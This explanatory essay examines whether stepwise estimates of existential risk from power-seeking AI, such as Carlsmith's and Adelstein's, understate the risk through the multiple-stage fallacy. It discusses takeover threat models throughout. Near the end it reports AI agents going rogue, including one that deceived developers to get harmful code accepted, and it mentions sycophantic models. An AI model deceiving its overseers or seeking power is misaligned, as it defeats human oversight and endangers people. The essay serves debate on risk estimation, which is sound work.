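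Garfinkel was surprised that the number was so small and would have predicted "closer to a couple percent", roughly five times as high. He was sympathetic to the idea that having so many steps had biased the result downwards, even if the argument really does have that many. Carlsmith replied that he was also sympathetic to this idea and was thinking about how to deal with it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, went further. His six numbers multiply to 44%, but he reported 65%, citing the multiple-stage fallacy among his reasons. Given his 77% for timelines, an overall risk of 65% implies about an 84% chance of catastrophe if APS systems become affordable, while his other five numbers multiply to 57%. Without any routes to catastrophe outside the six stages, those five would have to average about 97% instead of 89% to reach 84%. This is the kind of adjustment Yudkowsky had in mind, since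 small changes to each number raise the total by 21 points.

Soares's total fell from 77% with three premises to 69% with six. His off-the-cuff numbers for the six were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. He gave timelines 85% in both versions, so the difference comes from the other two premises in the shorter version. He gave each of those 95% as a single question and about 90% when he answered it in parts. This is about the most direct demonstration of the effect in the reviews, but it comes from one person who expected the result and was trying to illustrate it.

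Another reader merged the last three premises into one, gave it about 95%, and got roughly 50% overall, lower than the 65% to 85% they had expected. They had also "hopelessly anchored" on the report, and they thought another slump in AI research might justify some of the difference.

In all four cases the longer or more explicit calculation gave the lower number, as the charge predicts. The effect ranges from a factor of 1.1 for Soares to about five for Garfinkel. People whose product came out where they expected had little reason to write a comment about it, so these cases probably overstate how common the effect is. It's also unclear which number to trust when the two differ. Garfinkel's "couple percent" was a guess at what he would have said, and he didn't claim it was a better estimate than 0.4%.

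### Where Soares and Carlsmith differ

Soares's six-premise total of 69% is about 13.4 times Carlsmith's 5.1%. Dividing Soares's probability for each premise by Carlsmith's gives six ratios that multiply to 13.4. The logarithms of these ratios add up to the logarithm of 13.4, so each premise's share of the gap is the logarithm of its ratio divided by that sum.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio | Share of the gap |
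|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 85% | 1.31 | 10% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 100% | 1.25 | 9% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 2.25 | 31% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 95% | 1.46 | 15% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 2.38 | 33% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 | 2% |
| All six | 5.1% | 69% | 13.4 | 100% |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment make up about two thirds of the gap. Carlsmith attributed the gap to putting more weight than Soares on comparatively optimistic possibilities for many different variables. He therefore gave a significant probability to "no" on lots of premises where Soares was above 90%, "and this adds up". Although someone who alleges the fallacy could cite this explanation as an admission, Carlsmith and Soares argued about the variables in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and disagreed about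 several of them.

Soares and Carlsmith disagree partly about how much time and information people will have to solve alignment. Soares said that hoping AI systems will be easy to align sounds like hoping that your code won't have bugs. He pointed out that evolution selected humans very hard for reproductive success, and they still invented condoms. Carlsmith didn't think we could learn much from evolution about what happens when somebody intelligently tries to avoid that sort of failure. He gave some probability to systems simply doing what people train them to do. He also expected researchers to spend years working with systems that were already planning and strategically aware, and to learn about the real problem in that time. He expected developers to deploy systems in limited settings and withdraw them when something went wrong, and he worried that imagining a single "big red deploy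 button" was misleading.

They also disagree about how competent people will be. Soares expects the final stretch to look more like *Catch-22* than *Saving Private Ryan*. He imagines a company that sees its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone, retrains it until the plans no longer show up in its diagnostic tools, and then carries on. Carlsmith thought that such a blatant plan would cause much more alarm, though he was less sure about subtler signs. He suggested that they could use this case to turn a general difference in mood into specific predictions. He also noted that some kinds of incompetence help, because people who overreact to small accidents or distrust any strange new technology may slow down a dangerous one.

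The speed of capability gain may matter most, because it affects several premises at once. Soares thinks that steady improvements in an AI's thinking lead to sharp changes in what it can do. A system that gets 90% of the way through the reasoning needed to build working nanomachines doesn't get 90% of the effect. Carlsmith answered that there's also a big difference between flying and not flying, but the first planes in 1903 flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time before one could cross the Atlantic. He still found it plausible that making a model ten times larger could bring a dramatic jump. If capabilities jump, people have less time to solve alignment, and the first misaligned system to do serious damage is more likely to be able to disempower humanity. A forecaster who came to expect such jumps should therefore raise their numbers for premises 3 and 5 together.

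The other reviewers disagree about the same questions. Kokotajlo thought that a lot of optimism depended on warning shots, which are failures big enough to frighten people into action but small enough to survive. He also thought there were many ways not to get them. An anonymous software engineer on an AI research team was optimistic that warning shots and feedback would prevent the worst failures. Kokotajlo gave premise 4 a probability of 90% and the engineer gave it 10%, so that premise alone makes a ninefold difference to the total.

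Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave disempowerment a probability of 20%, compared a misaligned AI to China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, the world's second-largest military and, in his view, probably a desire for power. He was quite worried about China, but thought that competition and correction were generally very good at keeping such agents in check. Soares would presumably reply that no country can kill everyone else in an afternoon. So they disagree about what kind of thing an advanced AI is, and neither position depends on how many premises the argument is divided into.

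Some of the spread may also come from how people read the premises. In his questionnaire, Garfinkel wrote that he struggled to assign the main claim a probability because he was unsure what counted as "permanent disempowerment". He asked whether it would include the world of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which emulated human minds run the economy. Carlsmith replied that it depended on whether the emulations were human in the relevant sense and, if not, how far people had intended the change. Two reviewers who expect the same future can give very different numbers for premise 5 if they disagree about what counts as disempowerment.

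### The superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund started a project to have some of them review Carlsmith's report. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding and recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment.

Twenty-one superforecasters first read the report and gave their probabilities separately. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where forecasters could work as a team and challenge one another, and other superforecasters added their judgements. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023. The published figures are the medians of each forecaster's latest forecasts at that point.

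| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecaster median | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability about twice Carlsmith's, and the last three about one-fiftieth of his. With their numbers for the first three and his for the rest, the total would be 10.3%. Most of them therefore seem to expect powerful AI that is hard to align, but to think that people will nearly always contain it. This is another disagreement about the world, over the same premises as the dispute with Soares, who thinks people will rarely get a second chance.

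Carlsmith was especially reluctant to defer to the superforecasters on premise 6, because he thought that whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe was substantially a question of ethics. Replacing their estimate for that premise with his 95% would raise their total only to 0.5%.

Their questionnaire was very similar to the earlier one, but Good Judgment added a question about the multiple-stage fallacy. Good Judgment explained that people might fail to condition on the earlier premises or might avoid suitably extreme probabilities. It then asked forecasters whether the product of their numbers differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. The question was sensible, but explaining a bias before asking about it may lead people to report it.

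The group's median probability for all six premises being true was 1%, about five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying the medians for each premise. In the first round, some individual forecasters also gave an overall probability higher than the product of their probabilities for the premises. For one forecaster without special expertise in AI, the product was 2.8% and the overall probability was 5%. For one of the AI experts, the product was 0.4% and the overall probability was 15%, a gap so large that the expert may have had a broader kind of catastrophe in mind when giving the overall figure.

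### Why the fivefold gap is weak evidence

If the charge is right, a product should come out lower than a direct estimate of the same thing, and here it does. But a product of medians can differ from the median of the products even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters consider two premises:

- The first gives them 10% and 90%, for a total of 9%.
- The second gives them 90% and 10%, also for 9%.
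- The third gives them 10% and 10%, for 1%.

The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%, but the median of the three totals is 9%. The group's figures seem inconsistent by a factor of nine, even though every forecaster multiplied correctly.

The discrepancy went the other way among Open Philanthropy's reviewers. For the nine who answered all six premises, the medians are 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%, and their product is 9.6%. That is nearly three times the median of the reviewers' individual products, which is 3.5%. For the superforecasters, a fair test would compare each person's product with the same person's direct estimate, and then check how many of the direct estimates were separate judgements.

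Direct estimates of very small probabilities can also be unreliable, because somebody who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely may write 1% as a natural small number without considering whether 0.2% would be better. In that case the direct estimate is biased, rather than the multi-stage one. The superforecasters' median for disempowerment, given the earlier premises, was 5%. If they meant that and their other medians, an overall estimate of 1% is too high.

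Good Judgment also asked three questions about when AGI will arrive and one about existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. The superforecasters put 40% on AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, 6% on such a catastrophe by 2200. The product is 2.4%, twelve times the product of the six medians. The extra 130 years, from 2070 to 2200, surely explain part of the difference. AGI is a higher bar than an APS system, so the group could give AGI 40% and APS systems 80% without contradiction, though Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions justified such a large gap.

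If Carlsmith's estimate were five times too low, correcting it would raise it from 5.1% to about 26% and close about three fifths of the gap between him and Soares on a logarithmic scale. Kokotajlo's adjustment, a factor of 1.5, would raise Carlsmith's estimate only to 7.7% and close about a sixth of the gap. The fivefold differences come from people whose totals were around 1% or below. Kokotajlo couldn't have been five times too low, because his product was already 44%. Carlsmith's estimate is closer to those of the low group, but there is no good reason to assume that he shares their bias, if they have one.

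### How much weight the superforecasters deserve

Carlsmith said he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their numbers on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. But he admitted that since higher numbers from them would have made him more confident, their lower ones had to make him at least a little less confident. He added that much of the skill in forecasting may be in weighing considerations, which is hard to convey in a written argument.

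Results from a different tournament are a reason to be cautious about deferring to either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, from a 2022 contest with 169 participants. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Accuracy over three years doesn't show that someone is right about 2070, but the experts' higher estimates of AI risk can't be explained by worse forecasting in general.

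Good forecasters don't all give low numbers either. Most members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group Lifland helped start, had at least read Carlsmith's report, and the group discussed it section by section over several weeks. In 2022, they collectively put 25% on an existential catastrophe from a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. The group says its membership leans somewhat towards people from the effective altruism movement, because it found some members through social connections. Samotsvety's later deadline explains part of the difference from Good Judgment's 1%, but probably not most of it. Two groups with strong records read the same six premises and reached very different conclusions, which suggests that who is forecasting matters more than the format.

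### Whether the list shaped the numbers

Carlsmith's prediction came true, but his critics could have made the same one. If a list of premises leads people to shade each probability towards the middle, anyone who avoids the shading will disagree with them about the premises. The table would show the same numbers for disempowerment, 95% from Soares and 40% from Carlsmith, whether Carlsmith had shaded his number or expected people to recover from their mistakes.

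The reasons behind the numbers help a little. Carlsmith had specific reasons for expecting people to correct misaligned systems, and he would presumably hold them even if he had never written a list. But they would arguably support 60% about as well as 40%, and raising his estimates for both alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 60% would increase his total from 5.1% to 11.6%.

The reader who expected 65% to 85% pointed out that listing a premise can create doubt about it. Giving a premise 100% has the same effect on the product as leaving it out, so it shouldn't be any more controversial. But if someone lists the premise that the universe's vacuum hasn't decayed, people who wouldn't have listed it themselves might feel they should be humble and give it only 99%. Ten premises like that would lower the product by about a tenth.

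The superforecasters' 40% for the last premise may be a much bigger example. Perhaps most of them have thought about it and believe that a future run by AI systems could well be good. Or perhaps they gave that possibility so much weight because the questionnaire listed it as a separate step, and they would hardly have considered it if Good Judgment had asked only for the probability that AI permanently ruins the human future.

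## Other stepwise estimates of AI risk that met the charge

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Matthew Adelstein, who writes the philosophy blog Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed the book and gave his own stepwise estimate of 2.6%. He explained his reasoning at each stage, so readers can check whether he used the same reason twice, which is hard to do in Carlsmith's case.

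### Five ways to avoid catastrophe

Adelstein named five things that could prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI. On his account, AI kills or disempowers everyone only if all five fail.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 2. Roughly today's training methods are enough ("alignment by default") | 70% | 30% | 27% |
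| 3. Researchers solve alignment with better methods | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| 4. Near misses lead people to shut the AI down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| 5. The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

Each chance assumes that everything above it in the table has failed. Unlike Carlsmith's estimate, this one has no end date. Adelstein originally put the last chance at 30%. He lowered it in January 2026 after learning that an advanced model could probably run on a home computer. This change raised the total from 2.3% to 2.6%. He calls himself a "rosy optimist" but still thinks the world should be doing far more about the danger.

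He also used the multiplication to argue against near-certainty. Even someone who thinks each stage has a 90% chance of going wrong should put the overall risk at only 59%, he wrote, and 80% at each stage gives about one in three. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives a pessimist no reason to go no higher than 90% at each stage. Someone who thinks that alignment is extremely hard, and that this explains most of the other failures too, might say 98% at each stage, which gives an overall risk of about 90%.

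Adelstein answered the charge of the multiple-stage fallacy in advance. He agreed that people commit the fallacy, but added that they also go wrong by forgetting to multiply. He didn't think he was committing it, because he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He contrasted his estimate with Silver's, arguing that Trump would very probably get through the remaining stages if he got through the first three, whereas researchers might well solve alignment even if it doesn't come by default.

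### Harms on the method

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in early 2026 with *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes good and that Adelstein wasn't "obviously committing the most obvious sins". But he accused Adelstein of all three errors described in Yudkowsky's post: updating too little on the earlier stages, overlooking other routes to the outcome, and picking middling probabilities.

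Harms's evidence is strongest for his claim that Adelstein fails to update on the failure of earlier stages. Adelstein's third stage assumes that today's training methods have failed. Yet his reasons for optimism there include directing an AI's drives through reinforcement learning (rewarding the behaviour its trainers want) and training it in many environments so that its friendliness generalises. He had already used both to argue for alignment by default. Harms points out that if these methods had worked, there would be no third stage to consider.

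Some of Adelstein's other reasons do belong in the third stage. For example, he expects AI to do much of the alignment research, and he suggests training AIs to lie so that researchers can learn to recognise the signs. But if the standard methods have failed, alignment is probably harder than he thought, so he should be less hopeful about these newer methods too.

How much less depends on how closely the two stages are linked. Suppose alignment has a 75% chance of being tractable and a 25% chance of being hard, and today's methods work 90% of the time in the tractable case and 10% in the hard one. Overall they work 70% of the time, as Adelstein says. If they fail, the chance that alignment is hard rises to 75%. Suppose better methods would work 90% of the time in the tractable case and 30% in the hard one. Their chance of success is then 45%, well below Adelstein's 70%, and his total rises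 to 4.8%. To keep his 70%, he would have to believe that better methods work in 63% of the hard cases.

Correcting the double counting could raise his estimate to 8.6% at most, which would be his total if better methods had no chance of working once today's had failed.

Harms suggested merging the two stages, which on Adelstein's numbers gives a 91% chance that alignment succeeds one way or the other. Adelstein might have hesitated to give that figure in answer to a single question, because the solution has to arrive in time and, as Harms notes, developers have to use it in every AI that matters, even if it makes their systems slower or more expensive. Lowering the figure to 80% would more than double the total, to 5.8%.

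The accusation about middling probabilities is weaker. Harms bases it on Adelstein's remark that taking "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable doubt about many of them. An outside view judges a claim by how similar claims usually turn out, or by what other informed people think, without examining its details. Harms calls this a "nonsense move" and gives an example in which humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. Someone who knows nothing about 2093 in particular might give survival that year a reasonable-sounding 99% chance. If they do the same for every other year, the total risk comes to 63%.

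That is a good warning about vague numbers, but a hundred stages magnify a small error far more than five do. Shading can't explain Adelstein's result either. It moves a probability towards 50% but not past it, so if he shaded the 30%, 30% and 40% in his table, his unshaded figures were even lower. Five stages at 50% each would give 3.1%, slightly more than he got. Listing possible safeguards may have led him to give each a generous share of the probability, as the unpacking effect would predict, but Harms doesn't show that it did.

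Adelstein's remark has another problem. He was explaining why he didn't move closer to several people he respects whose estimates are much higher: about 10% for the philosopher Toby Ord, 20% for the researcher Carl Shulman, and a third for both Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. These average 24%. Deferring to such people one step at a time loses the connection between each person's answers, just as it did for the outsider who averaged an optimist and a pessimist premise by premise. Adelstein also had reasons for not deferring that don't depend on the stages, including his view that deferring would have served him badly on earlier existential risks.

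### Routes outside the five stages

Harms listed several routes to disaster that the 2.6% estimate didn't cover. The most obvious is that people might use an obedient AI to commit some horrific act. Adelstein had already given about 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in ways other than misalignment, so leaving misuse out of the 2.6% was a choice about scope. Harms thought misuse should count anyway, because a reader deciding whether to build superintelligence doesn't care which kind of disaster follows. He conceded in a footnote that this argument comes close to swapping one claim for another.

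Another route does fall within Adelstein's question. In Harms's paraphrase of the five stages, which Adelstein agreed was accurate, alignment by default means that "the large majority" of powerful AIs end up aligned. One rogue system might still take everyone hostage with a weapon that could wipe out organic life, such as an engineered organism that existing immune systems can't fight. Harms also mentioned a slower process, in which people keep handing over power to AI because anyone who refuses gets outcompeted.

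Adelstein assigned 82% probability to worlds where developers build superintelligence and alignment succeeds at the second or third stage. If a rogue minority or a gradual loss of control led to catastrophe in only one in twenty of those worlds, that would add about four percentage points and bring the total to 6.7%. The routes to catastrophe outside Carlsmith's stages seemed unlikely to raise his estimate by that much. Harms found a real gap here but didn't estimate its size.

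He proposed replacing the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because a warning shot stops them, and if they do build it, things might be fine. Regrouped this way, Adelstein's numbers give an 85% chance that someone builds it and nobody shuts it down, then a 3% chance of catastrophe. The product is still 2.6%, so the regrouping only shows how confident Adelstein has to be that superintelligence will turn out fine. Harms thinks anyone who puts the risk below 5%, given that someone builds it, is overconfident or uninformed. Using 5% would raise Adelstein's overall estimate to 4.5%.

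### Harms on the stages themselves

Most of Harms's reply is about AI, and these arguments would apply equally to a direct estimate. The table shows Adelstein's total if he concedes one stage and keeps his estimates for the rest.

| Change to Adelstein's estimate | New total |
|---|---|
| Somebody certainly builds superintelligence | 2.9% |
| Alignment by default certainly fails | 8.6% |
| Alignment certainly fails, by default and with better methods | 28.8% |
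| A shutdown after near misses has a 33% chance instead of 60% | 4.3% |
| A misaligned AI can certainly defeat humanity | 3.2% |

Alignment matters far more than anything else on the list, and Harms thought he and Adelstein were least likely to agree on it. Adelstein observed that existing models seem friendly, that reinforcement learning pushes them towards behaviour people like, and that their written reasoning hadn't shown them seriously considering a takeover. Harms answered that they look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much damage. As counterexamples, he named Microsoft's Sydney, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had become sycophantic through training on human approval. Adelstein conceded to him in private that the reason was less that the models were nice than that "they weren't agentic".

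Harms also argued that training on human approval teaches an AI to say what its trainers want to hear, so an AI trained this way by slaveholders would have learned to defend slavery. A LessWrong commenter replied that an AI only needs to act well in the role people give it, without having solved all of ethics, and that an AI more ethical than the person it replaces would be an improvement. That seems a fair standard for an assistant, but Harms thought a stricter one should apply to a system that might gain a lot of power.

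The same commenter pointed out that Harms had misread Adelstein. Harms had criticised the specific technique of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), while Adelstein was using the name for current alignment methods in general. Harms checked with Adelstein and accepted the correction. It weakens part of Harms's criticism of alignment by default, because developers have added other methods since RLHF. But it makes the double counting worse, because if the second stage covers current methods in general, more of the ideas Adelstein lists under the third have already failed by then.

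Adelstein would be very surprised if AI went from harmless to destroying the world without a period of near misses. He thinks people would ban a technology that had visibly tried to seize power, and points to the reaction against nuclear energy after Chernobyl. Harms also expects such a period, but doubts that it will frighten enough people in time. Countries went on building nuclear plants after Chernobyl, and he thinks governments are more likely to close civilian projects and race one another with state-controlled ones.

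Harms then used Adelstein's method of multiplying probabilities against him. A shutdown requires the AI to do something scary, people to notice, enough of them to unite against it, their side to win, and the ban to last. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%. A reader commented on the essay that if doom needs many things to go wrong, then safety needs only one thing to go right, so the two can't both be improbable. That is true of doom and safety overall, but Harms was discussing one way of reaching safety, which may well need several things to go right.

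Harms's 33% is open to the same charge he makes. People who have noticed a rogue AI and united against it are much more likely to ban it than people in a randomly chosen future. If the first step has an 80% chance and each later step has a 95% chance given the earlier ones, a shutdown is 65% likely, slightly above Adelstein's 60%. Harms was partly teasing, but he gave no conditional probabilities of his own.

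Adelstein doubts that intelligence is enough for an AI to take over. A superintelligence might need experiments it couldn't hide, or there may be no cheap technology that kills everyone. He notes that John von Neumann, perhaps the smartest person who ever lived, couldn't have conquered the world. Harms replied that software can copy itself, earn money, hire people and run factories and robots, and that it might win by persuasion without any violence. He also thought Adelstein had forgotten the earlier stages, since an AI that nobody has caught or turned against doesn't need to hide its experiments. The stage hardly affects the total either way.

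Adelstein faced the charge again in a debate with Liron Shapira, released in February 2026 as Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*. Shapira, who puts the risk at 50%, spent several minutes on the charge and was not convinced by the low estimate. In a comment on Harms's essay, Shapira admitted that he couldn't identify what was wrong with the stages during the debate. Adelstein's answers to Harms were mostly clarifications, and the conditioning defence in his review remains his main written reply to the charge.

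### Bates and the typical world

Adelstein also wrote that when an argument has several controversial steps, "the uncertainty compounds". Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, had based an entire estimate on a more exact version of this idea in a 2022 essay for a contest run by the FTX Future Fund.

Bates took Carlsmith's six steps, removed the 2070 deadline, and asked 42 people interested in AI risk for their probability for each step. With each averaging method Bates first tried, the risk was around 10% to 50%. The respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, and their answers roughly matched the products of their steps. This is some evidence against the charge, but the respondents, like Carlsmith's reviewers, may have multiplied their steps first and then reported the result as their direct estimate.

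Bates nonetheless arrived at 1.6%, and concluded that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. To get the low figure, Bates treated each step's probability as unknown, drew a value for each of the six steps from the spread of answers, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times to see which products were typical.

When uncertain probabilities are multiplied, the typical result is usually lower than the average result. Suppose a catastrophe needs two things to happen, and each has a chance of either 10% or 90%, but nobody knows which. The four combinations are equally likely and give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The risk is 9% or less in three of the four, so we probably live in a low-risk world. But the average risk is 25%, which is also the product of the two average chances, 50% and 50%. Bates summarised the results with the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 12.5% in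 this example.

A commenter thought the estimate should take the mean probability for each step and then multiply the means. For a decision, this is right as long as the uncertainties are independent. If a climber picks at random from four ropes whose chances of snapping are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, the climber has a 25% chance of falling, even though the typical rope has only a 9% chance of snapping. Adelstein made the same point in his review. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1%, an 8% chance that it is zero and a 2% chance that it is 30% should put the overall risk at 1.5%, which is above the 1% they consider most likely.

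Bates answered that most of the respondents were wrong because they gave single probabilities when they should have been uncertain about them. But someone who says 50% because they can't tell whether a chance is 10% or 90% has already accounted for that uncertainty. Bates had borrowed the method from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no signs of alien civilisations. It suits their question because they wanted to know how likely the galaxy is to be empty, and a small chance of a very crowded galaxy barely changes that probability. But a funder deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe has to weight the dangerous scenarios by how bad they are.

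The distribution is still useful for deciding what to research. Bates recommended spending much more on learning whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and singled out the question of whether people could stop an AI that already had substantial resources. Respondents who called themselves experts put the chance of people correcting a misbehaving AI at about one in four, while the others put it at roughly one in two.

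Drawing the six values separately pushes the result down further, because it can combine an optimist's answer to one step with a pessimist's answer to the next. Bates checked whether low answers tended to come from the same people. Five of the 42 people gave exactly one probability below 10%, and another five gave two or more. Bates accepted that this was more clustering than chance would produce, but thought it was not enough to overturn the conclusion. That may be true for the typical world, but ignoring the clustering makes the estimate of average risk too low, just as averaging reviewers premise by premise does.

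Another objection was that the model was too conjunctive. Bates didn't recognise the word from statistical modelling and replied that a good model multiplies where it should multiply and adds where it should add. Bates also argued that if even four or so of the steps are required, low-risk worlds will still outnumber high-risk ones. The objector asserted that other routes existed but didn't put numbers on them, so it is unclear how much they would have changed the 1.6% estimate.

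They could even reverse the effect. Suppose that in the earlier example either event is enough to cause the catastrophe. The four risks become 19%, 91%, 91% and 99%. The average is 75%, and the typical world is now more dangerous than the average. Bates granted that the results "only hold under quite specific structural assumptions", and the assumption about whether the catastrophe requires both events or just one determines whether uncertainty makes the typical world look safer or more dangerous.

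## How the estimate changes as its first premises come true

People can check a stepwise estimate before the whole story has played out. Once the first steps have happened, the product of the remaining probabilities is what the forecaster should now believe, and that number may already look wrong. This was how Yudkowsky faulted Silver, whose figures gave Trump one chance in four with four of the six stages behind him. Carlsmith's first two premises say that people can affordably build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so. Setting both to 100% and leaving the other four alone gives:

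0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%

This is nearly double the original 5.1%, because Carlsmith gave the first two premises a 52% chance of both being true.

### The argument over the 80%

The second premise was challenged in August 2025, in the comments on Buck Shlegeris's *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025). Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that pressing AI companies for cheap safety measures improves one's thinking because their well-informed staff will notice bad arguments, whereas campaigners for drastic change mostly address people who know much less about AI.

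Yudkowsky asked how the moderates at Open Philanthropy had come to believe things that look absurd in retrospect. His examples included a forecast that put the median arrival of AGI at 2050 and Carlsmith's 5%, which Yudkowsky called a multiple-stage fallacy estimate and said "involved only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". He thought that moderates end up with beliefs that sound moderate, but that how moderate a belief sounds has no bearing on whether it is true.

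A commenter replied that this was false as stated, because Carlsmith's 80% was the probability of strong incentives to build APS systems. People might try to build something without strong incentives, and an agentic AI is an APS system only if it also has advanced capability and strategic awareness. Yudkowsky accepted this correction and another from Shlegeris, explaining that he had been posting from his phone.

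The commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that the report suffers from the fallacy, but would have given the premise about strong incentives only about 90%. A second person thought 90% was much too low and offered to bet on it. This person suggested that spending more than $1 billion a year towards the goal should count as strong incentives, and had trouble imagining a definition that wasn't already met. The commenter replied that "strong" meant far more than $1 billion, and that the premise was about the time when APS systems become feasible, by which point another kind of AI might be more competitive. After further thought, the commenter raised the estimate to about 95%. The two presumably agreed that people would already pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system. They disagreed partly because Carlsmith explains what he means by incentives but not how large they must be to count as strong.

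Raising Carlsmith's 80% to 95% would only raise his total from 5% to 6.1%. It's also hard to show that 80% was a mistake, since an event with an 80% chance happens four times out of five.

John Wentworth, another participant, defended Yudkowsky's use of the example. He argued that, unlike an ordinary mistake, one that seems "blindingly obvious" once people think about it is evidence of a systematic fault in someone's thinking, in this case supposedly a desire to look moderate. Another participant objected that hindsight bias makes such claims of obviousness nearly worthless. Someone who was unsure at the time and calls the answer obvious after learning it hasn't learned any new argument.

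The objection seems right for premise 2. Soares deserves credit for giving it 100% in 2021, but the anonymous engineer among Carlsmith's reviewers gave it 50% and Thorstad gave it 20%, so the premise wasn't obvious to everyone who had studied the report. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the thread added that Carlsmith's report was unrepresentative of moderate thinking, and that a few anecdotes are a dangerous way to defend a broad world view.

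### Whether the first two premises are now true

Premise 1 requires systems with all three APS properties. The capability condition is met. It requires only that AI outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in September 2026 that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities".

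The evidence for planning includes several incidents of AI agents going rogue. TechSpot (2026) lists an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a German wiki that agents took over. In another incident, an agent tried to trick real developers into accepting harmful code. The agents probably could not have done these things without carrying out a plan of several steps. The attempt to trick developers also suggests some strategic awareness, because the agent apparently treated their approval as an obstacle and deception as a way past it. Carlsmith's definition requires more, however: a reasonably accurate model of what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. Premise 1 therefore looks true, though some doubt remains, mostly about strategic awareness.

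If premise 1 is true, premise 2 is hard to deny. The main doubt in the 2025 exchange, that another kind of AI might win out, mostly disappears if companies are already building APS systems and competing to improve them. To allow for error, a reader could still give each premise 95%, which lowers the estimate from 9.9% to 8.9%.

However, the premises may have come true only in a weak sense. As Carlsmith warned, some APS systems might not be very threatening. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers the risk from current models low, according to TechSpot, but worries about a superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself. If he is right, people have built APS systems, but not yet the ones most likely to disempower anybody. Someone who had those stronger systems in mind when they assigned a probability to premise 1 doesn't yet know whether it will come true.

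The next table applies the same recalculation to other people who gave numbers for the six premises.

| Forecaster | Chance given to premises 1 and 2 together | Original product | Product if both are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (medians) | 72% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Garfinkel | 24% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Anonymous engineer | 45% | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Carlsmith | 52% | 5.1% | 9.9% |
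| Levinstein | 49% | 11% | 23% |
| Lifland | 59% | 30% | 51% |
| Kokotajlo | 69% | 44% | 63% |
| Soares | 85% | 69% | 81% |

Aschenbrenner's estimate rises fivefold, because much of his optimism came from doubting that APS systems would arrive by 2070. But the forecasters stay in the same order. Soares's estimate was 13.4 times Carlsmith's and is still 8.2 times as high, so most of their disagreement is about the four premises that remain.

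### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

Carlsmith had already decided that a number like 9.9% was too low. In May 2022, he added notes to the report saying that his estimate was now above 10%, but he didn't explain why until *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). His earlier estimates of 65% for APS systems arriving and 5% for catastrophe implied that he would see about an 8% chance of catastrophe once such systems existed. But when he imagined facing a machine that outstrips people in science, strategy and persuasion, and then billions of them, he expected to be "more than 8% scared".

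In the essay, Carlsmith describes something very close to one of the errors Yudkowsky included under the multiple-stage fallacy, which is updating less on an imagined event than on a real one. He never mentions the fallacy, though, and he doesn't blame the number of premises. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet when he first used one of the newest, he reacted at a gut level as if this were news. He thanks Kokotajlo for pointing out some of these dynamics years earlier.

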